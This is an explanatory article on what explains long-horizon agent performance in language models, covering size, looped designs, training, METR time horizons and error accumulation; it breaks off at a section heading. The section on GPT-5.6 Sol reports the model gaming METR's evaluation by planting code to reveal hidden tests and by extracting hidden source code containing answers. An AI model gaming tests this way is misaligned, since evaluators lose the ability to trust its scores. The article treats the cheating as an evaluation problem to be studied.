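# What explains long-horizon task performance in large language models

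## Long tasks and three explanations for success at them

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue a piece of text from very large amounts of writing. At first people used them mainly to answer questions. Developers now also connect them to tools and let them work on their own, and some of these tasks take hundreds of steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Researchers disagree about what made this possible. The cause may be the larger size of newer models, a design that repeats more computation inside the model before each word, or better training for long tasks. These changes tend to arrive together, which is the main reason it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

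### An agent at work

Software repair is a good example of such work. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 real software projects, averaging 292,000 lines of code each, and told them to find and fix as many bugs as they could. The models got no hints about where the bugs were. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models in the study, averaged 233 turns per project. In each turn, the model writes a command, such as a search for a word in the files, and receives the output. According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), agents usually locate the relevant files, read them, edit them, run the tests and revise, though they often repeat or mix these stages.

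A language model alone only produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, to carry out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text so far, and sends the whole text back to the model. This loop repeats until a reply contains no tool request. An agent is a language model running in such a loop.

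A long-horizon task is one with many steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI agents on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in the light of earlier attempts. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds changes to shared state to the definition. For example, a file that the agent altered at step 20 is the file it has to work with at step 180. Later changes can therefore undo earlier work, as happened in the bug hunt, where 28 repairs passed their tests at some point during a run but failed them at the end.

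Lieret and colleagues tested fairly directly whether length itself does harm. On 20 of the projects, they told the models which lines needed repair. Sol fixed 19.2% of the bugs when it handled them all in a single run and 39.2% when each bug had its own run. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna went from 10.7% to 31.3%. Separate runs also leave room for more work on each bug, so shorter length may not explain the whole gain. Finding the bugs was a bigger obstacle than length. In one long run, Sol scored 4.8% with no help and 75.3% when given the original bug reports instead of the line numbers. A low score on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the agent cannot keep going.

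### Human hours, steps and running time

People measure the length of a task by the hours a human would need, the steps an agent takes, or the hours the agent runs. These measures can differ greatly for the same task. METR's "time horizon", probably the best-known measure, uses human hours, and METR (2026) warns that it is not how long an AI can work independently.

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks that may take a professional hours to days, and stopped every agent after 50 turns. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives all three quantities for 20 large software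 jobs.

| Tasks | Human time | Agent's steps | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 40–400 hours | median 2,347 | limit of 2–10 hours |
| SWE-Bench Pro | hours to days | limit of 50 | not stated |
| MirrorCode, gotree only | 2–17 weeks | not stated | 14 hours |
| SWE-sweep | not stated | mean 233 for Sol, limit of 1,000 | limit of 12 hours |

The step count is the least trustworthy of the three. For SWE-bench, an older and widely used set of bug repairs, Desai and colleagues list a median of 187 steps, while *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives an average of 28. Different agents or different definitions of a step could explain the gap. A high count can also result from failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated company that took 98 actions in 22 minutes.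 It had sent a question to the wrong colleague, and it spent the last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. They distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated failures can make a task that needs twenty operations take eighty.

Running time has a similar weakness, since it depends on hardware speed and budget. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, but that figure alone does not show whether the task was hard or the agent was slow. Human time at least stays the same when the agent changes, so it suits comparisons between models.

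### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with information from earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's computation depends on its parameters, which are numbers learned in training. A model's size is usually measured by its total number of parameters. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

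Serial depth is the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that a model performs before it must write a token. In an ordinary model, the number of layers determines serial depth.

The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once. Agents fill it quickly because the harness resends the whole history at every turn. Desai and colleagues found that the median run used 7.6 million tokens, and that across all runs only about 0.5% of tokens were written by the models; most of the rest was old material being resent. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction, which lets a model with a small window work on a very long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore distinguishes long context, a property of the model, from long horizon, a property of the task.

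Training usually has two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to improve its prediction of the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding, the score can be whether the tests pass. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes the same procedure for office work on a computer. The model receives a screenshot and writes a mouse or keyboard action, and the harness carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails. Such training normally changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

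Models with this kind of training also write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning before the answer or action. Raschka's example is a request for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7.

### What each explanation predicts

If size explains success at long tasks, then of two models with the same training and serial depth, the one with more parameters should finish longer tasks. More parameters let a model store more, and an agent that has already stored the details of a programming language and its common faults should make fewer mistakes at each step. This comparison is difficult to arrange because an obvious way to enlarge a model is to add layers, which also increases its serial depth.

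Looped transformers allow depth and parameter count to be varied separately, because they apply the same layers several times in one forward pass. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Raschka takes as an example, the text goes through the same 22 layers twice, which gives 44 layer applications with the parameters of 22 layers. Comparing a looped model of this kind with an ordinary 22-layer model shows what repetition adds when size stays fixed. Comparing it with an ordinary model that has 44 different layers shows what more parameters add when depth stays fixed. If repeated computation explains success at long tasks, most of the gain should come from running the 22 layers twice, and little more from replacing the repeats with new layers. One complication is that the looped model needs about as much computation as the one with 44 different layers.

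Raschka summarises experiments from *Beyond Parameters* (2025) in which extra loops barely changed the amount of memorised information but improved results on multi-step mathematics problems. This suggests that extra loops would help an agent work out why a test fails but do little for one that lacks a fact about the software, though finding real bugs takes both reasoning and knowledge of the software.

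The training explanation predicts that two copies of one base model will perform differently on long tasks if they are trained differently. Short tasks are easier to build and score, and a fixed budget allows more attempts at them, so a model may have had little practice at long ones. Practice could teach it to check its work or to drop an approach that keeps failing. It would count against this explanation if the extra training helped only on short tasks, or only when the model was also made larger.

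The causes may also interact. A large model might gain more than a small one from the same training, in which case there would be no single answer to how much of the improvement is due to size.

### Loops and chains of thought

Looping is easy to confuse with a longer chain of thought, because both make the model do more computation in sequence. If a model has serial depth *d* and writes *T* tokens of reasoning, its longest chain of computations is about *T* × *d*. An ordinary model with 22 layers that writes 100 tokens performs 2,200 layer applications in sequence. Running the layers twice per token doubles this to 4,400, as does having the ordinary model write 200 tokens.

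A loop sends the last layer's full output straight back to the first layer, whereas a chain of thought passes it to the first layer of the next pass only as a single token, although the model can still use some intermediate results from earlier tokens. Unlike a loop, a chain of thought also produces text, which takes up room in the context window. People can read this text, though it may not accurately describe what happened inside the model.

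An experiment on loops therefore has to control how much the model writes, since writing more can have a large effect without any change to the model. Lieret and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna at three levels of reasoning effort, with the same parameters, training and harness, and it fixed 0.5%, 1.4% and 2.5% of the bugs. The average number of turns also rose, from 22 to 75 to 204, so the gain could come from longer reasoning or just from more searching. Across different models, more turns did not always go with more fixes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 323 turns per project, more than Sol, but fixed only 1.3% of the bugs, compared with Sol's 4.7%.

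### Why a new product settles little

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles and generalisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. According to press reports before its release, Astra has a looped design. Raschka thinks the reports are probably right, but attributes most of the improvement to better training methods and data. This expert judgement is reasonable, but the two scores cannot confirm it, because at least four things may have contributed to the difference: size, internal design, training and harness. Even if each had only two possible settings, there would be sixteen combinations, and a pair of models covers only two of them.

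In the bug hunt, Sol scored 4.7% and Luna, a smaller model from the same release, scored 2.5% at the same effort setting. This gap measures the effect of size only if OpenAI designed and trained the two models alike.

The harness is the only item on the list that outsiders can hold constant, and it can affect the results. On a subset of the projects, Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs when run in the simple harness that Lieret and colleagues used for every model, and 1.6% when run in OpenAI's Codex. But a shared harness can put some models at a disadvantage because, as Raschka points out, developers tend to train a model with one main harness in mind. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and still list how to divide credit between model and harness as an open problem.

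Better evidence has to come from experiments that change one thing at a time. Some researchers train their own models to do this. Others use open models that share a published base, so they at least know the starting point. Both groups usually work with models much smaller than the ones that now do the longest tasks, so their findings about which cause matters most may not hold for larger models.

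## METR's time horizons and the hours that developers claim

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited evidence that AI agents can finish longer tasks than they used to. It covers the large commercial models that controlled experiments usually leave out, and puts them on one scale. Developers report the same ability in other ways, such as hours of unattended work or quotations from customers, and their figures can differ from METR's by a factor of ten or more.

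### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. Because the professionals are new to the project, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

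Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's method page gives six independent runs per task, while METR (2026), in a March note on the statistics, gives eight as the typical number. Each run either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

*p* = σ(*β* (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. Each agent has its own *h* and *β*, fitted so that the predictions match its passes and failures as closely as possible. If a task's human time equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

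METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that slope, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and about 23% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's even chance of success at about that length is an average over tasks with very different results. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5 can do a particular two-hour job.

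### The results up to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). On the new set, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

METR then found a mistake in its calculation. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, most tasks are shorter than the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In the table, the figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January, before the correction.

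| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes – 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 11 h 59 min | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (corrected) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

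The original paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the January tasks, it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Some of this apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. The old tasks gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, and the switch lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The March correction should have slowed the trend only slightly, because a 20% cut undoes about a third of one doubling.

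### Where the measure gives out

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR already described the set as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives much the same reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for not taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

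With so few long tasks, odd things happen to the curve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there force the whole curve to be shallower, which moves the 50% point further out. Remove those failures and the curve can drop more steeply. An agent that was strictly better would have received a lower score. (Its 80% horizon, which went from a little over one hour to more than two, moved in the expected direction.)

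A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon just as much. METR has published some of its tasks, so models may have seen them in training. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to make something run better or faster, and Opus 4.6 seems especially good at these. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the result, which seems right, since the set has only five machine-learning tasks of this type.

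The human times are also noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, so the noise probably inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

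Another analysis found an error in the opposite direction. METR's human times leave out people who tried a task and failed, so they presumably understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because if every human time were wrong by the same factor, all the horizons would shift together without changing the rate of growth. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon of any single model.

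Even if the doubling time is reliable, some doublings may require less improvement in models than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in the years when models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range may have required less improvement than the chart suggests.

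### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent cheats, meaning that it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method to get a better score. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same simple harness. In one case, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

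| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of scoring alone makes the horizon in the last row about 24 times the horizon in the first, which is equivalent to roughly 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

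Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

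### The November 2026 update

METR released a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026, including much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is close to the earlier trend. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the older problem remains despite the longer tasks.

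Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged whether they would use the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

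METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a trend, but Epoch AI has reported a similar shortfall in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

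### What developers report

Developers have reported running times much longer than METR's time horizons for the same models. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours on METR's older tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked continuously for more than 24 hours in internal tests. METR's estimate for that model was just under 3 hours.

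These figures are compatible because they measure different things. METR's figure is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes about half the time, while the developers' figures are how long the agent ran in the longest runs they chose to mention. Launch claims usually leave out how many other runs failed, how good the result was, and how long a person would have taken. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a successful 30-hour run should represent much more than 30 hours of human work. Some reports on METR's own results also confuse running time with human time. For instance, gentic.news explained GPT-5.4's time horizon of about 5.7 hours as a measure of how long a model can work autonomously.

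Benchmark scores at least come with a success rate. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI presents the shorter running time as an advantage. But an average score doesn't show whether the failures were concentrated in the longest tasks. A model could gain seven points by improving only on short tasks.

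Customer quotations are weaker evidence. In the same post, the company behind the coding agent Devin praises Astra's results "on our internal testing benchmark". Readers can't inspect that benchmark or see how other models did on it, and Devin has its own harness, which may account for some of the result. OpenAI also chose which customers to quote. A quotation can still suggest that the model helps with someone's actual work, which many benchmarks don't show.

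Some developers include assessments by METR itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a summary of METR's assessment. In it, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on Sol, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. An outside assessment is better than a company's word alone, but part of the evidence is private in both cases.

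The newest type of report uses data from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google (in the Gemini 4 Argon model card) have published figures on how well AI does the work their employees give it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal reports that Naam puts the real-world horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

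Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the comparison has several weaknesses. Naam derived the longer figures from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, not from METR measurements of these models. Employees may also ask for things that are impossible or that depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have, whereas METR writes its tasks to be self-contained. And employees judge success by whether they can use the result, which is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based partly on access to four companies' internal models, also found that performance depended on the type of work. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or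 weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at work that needs strategic judgment.

### Five reasons why longer tasks may be harder

It isn't obvious why tasks that take people longer should also be harder for models, which don't get tired and write code much faster than people do. There are at least five plausible reasons, and each would favour a different account of recent progress.

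One explanation is that long tasks tend to be vaguer. A ten-line function is easy to specify and check, but a large program involves design choices that no test can settle, such as how to keep the code easy to change. If models mainly lack the judgment to make these choices, training is the most likely bottleneck, because reinforcement learning needs a score and nobody has a good automatic way to score that judgment. METR's November results on open-ended tasks fit this account. It explains less about the older tasks, all of which a program could score, although planning experiments well still helps on the longest ones.

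Long tasks may also require more specialised knowledge. Many of METR's longest tasks involve cryptography or machine learning and require practical know-how that is hard to find with a web search. Larger models would have an advantage here because they can store more knowledge, though training on the right material would help too. Lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle in METR's tasks, because current models know a lot about both fields. It could matter more in professions that write down less of their know-how.

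Perhaps the most popular explanation is that agents make occasional random mistakes, and a longer task gives them more chances to make a fatal one. This must be partly true, but the simplest version doesn't fit METR's data. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly 4 hours, but the actual figure is a little over 1 hour. GPT-5's results are even harder to explain this way. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding at each two-hour task, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time, but they did so for about two thirds of the tasks. Most of those failures can't be bad luck. It seems that certain tasks required something GPT-5 couldn't do.

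To the extent that random mistakes matter, they are not evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others. A larger model, a model that repeats more computation before each word, and a better-trained model could all make fewer mistakes per step.

Fourth, long runs may put models in situations they rarely met in training. After several hours, most of the text in the model's context is its own earlier work, including its errors. The model learned to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes may be another mistake. If this is the main problem, training on long tasks should help a great deal, and adding parameters might help very little.

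The last reason is that agents manage time and effort poorly. An agent with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to decide how long to spend on each idea and when to give one up. Models are often bad at judging how long their actions take, and they tend to persist with failing approaches. This again favours training as the explanation, though a harness that showed the agent a clock might fix part of the problem with little work.

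Three of the five reasons therefore point mainly towards training, and none points specifically towards repeated computation. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

### Why a time horizon doesn't reveal its cause

METR's formula has two numbers for each agent, *h* and *β*, and both come entirely from the agent's passes and failures. Two models could have the same horizon, one because it is very large and the other because its training was excellent, and the formula wouldn't show the difference. Plotting horizons against release dates doesn't separate these causes either, because size, design, training and harness usually change together.

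In its original paper, METR attributed the progress to better logical reasoning, better use of tools, and greater reliability and self-awareness. These describe what the newer agents do well, and any of the three explanations could account for them. *METR Time Horizons* also links the faster growth since 2024 to increased spending on reinforcement learning, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the spending caused it.

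Researchers could learn something about causes from time horizons if they calculated them for versions of one model that differ in a single respect. Some have started to do this for the chain of thought, as in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. To do the same for size and training, outsiders would need several versions of the same commercial model, which developers rarely release.

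## The execution experiment: model size and errors that add up

METR's results can't show which cause made agents better at long tasks, so some researchers have built artificial tasks with simple, nearly identical steps. This lets them change a task's length while keeping almost everything else the same. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used one of these tasks to test the effect of model size. Larger models completed more steps before failing, even though most of the smaller ones could do a single step almost perfectly. Part of the explanation is that small differences in accuracy per step add up over a long task.

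### How small errors limit long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance on one step doesn't depend on the others, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. To find the length at which success falls to a rate *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

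| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When *p* is close to 1, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% adds half a percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it increases the length from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes another quarter of a point. Task lengths can therefore keep doubling while scores on short tests barely change, which is the "illusion" in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) similarly argue that benchmarks with short tasks and a single attempt can't measure how reliability declines as tasks get longer.

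In the bug hunt described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 233 turns per project. An agent with 99% accuracy per turn would complete 233 turns without a mistake about 10% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 79% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, and their error rate may change during a task, so these figures are only a starting point.

### A task that needs no planning

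Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they gave the models the plan and all the necessary information. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote the new total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57.

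The experiment covered four sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), with 100 runs each. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Smaller models generally failed sooner. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. Doing so by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect start.

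The models could do the individual operations reliably. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, accuracy stayed close to perfect over many turns. It declined slowly when the models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and it was lowest when they had to both look up each number and keep the total.

### What a larger model adds

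It isn't obvious why size should help with such a simple task, because the prompt already contains all the knowledge it requires.

One reason is that a single-turn test can't distinguish between very good models. In 100 first turns, a model with 99% accuracy makes one mistake on average, while a model with 99.9% accuracy usually makes none. That difference is hard to detect, but the second model would go ten times as long before making a mistake. Larger models are also more accurate after a long history. When all the answers in the history were correct, accuracy at turn 100 rose with size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect.

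The inner workings of the larger models are less clear. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models may contain several circuits that do the same calculation, so that an error in one matters less. They tried to imitate this by taking a vote among many runs of one model, but this helped only a little.

With ten words per turn, larger models again lasted longer than smaller ones when the models could write out their reasoning. This is fairly strong evidence that larger models execute more reliably, and the difference can't be due to their knowing more facts about the task.

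The experiment is weaker evidence that the number of parameters is the cause. The larger models in these families generally have more layers, so serial depth increased along with size. Their developers may also have trained the different sizes differently. Some of Qwen3-8B's errors came from writing the whole sum in the space for the answer, which the rules did not allow, rather than from losing count. With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to calculate how many extra turns a given increase in size would add.

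### Errors that lead to more errors

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply due to earlier errors carrying over.

The decline in accuracy had two likely causes. The context was getting longer, which can make models less accurate whatever the text contains. Or the model's own wrong answers might have made further wrong answers more likely. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose how many would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers rose had to come from the errors, because the length stayed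 the same.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even when the history was perfect, and adding wrong answers to it reduced their accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of past errors self-conditioning. This result supports the earlier suggestion that a model tends to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Larger models could sustain longer tasks but were still prone to self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their context were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as increasing with size, which is plausible because larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including patterns of error.

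### What a chain of thought changes

Written reasoning removed the effect of past errors in some models. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Gemma 3 models, which were only told to think step by step, still became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose.

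This comparison suggests that training matters, but the two groups also differed in how much earlier text stayed in their context. Sinha and colleagues removed Qwen3's reasoning from earlier turns but had to keep Gemma 3's, because the model stopped reasoning without it. The shorter context may have helped the Qwen3 models. In a separate test with reasoning turned off, Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns. Deleting history is safe in this task because the model needs only the latest total to continue, but in ordinary work the deleted part might contain an important instruction.

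Reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and measured the most words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, couldn't add up more than six.

| Model with reasoning | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
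|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | more than 100 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so model size can't explain the difference between them. The gap between GPT-5 and the other commercial models is harder to interpret because their developers haven't published enough about how the models differ.

These results fit the idea that long tasks require more sequential computation. Voting across runs used about as many tokens as a chain of thought but helped much less, so extra computation seems to work best when each step can build on the one before. In this experiment, the extra sequential computation came from writing tokens, not from loops inside the model.

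Adding a list of numbers is also an imperfect test of serial depth, because a model could in theory add them all in parallel with a fixed number of layers. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, which a fixed number of layers probably can't do for arbitrarily long chains. Without written reasoning, the models failed to multiply even two matrices, though they managed substantially longer chains with it. But multiplying two matrices already involves several lookups, multiplications and additions, so the failure may be due more to the difficulty of one step than to the length of the chain.

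### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

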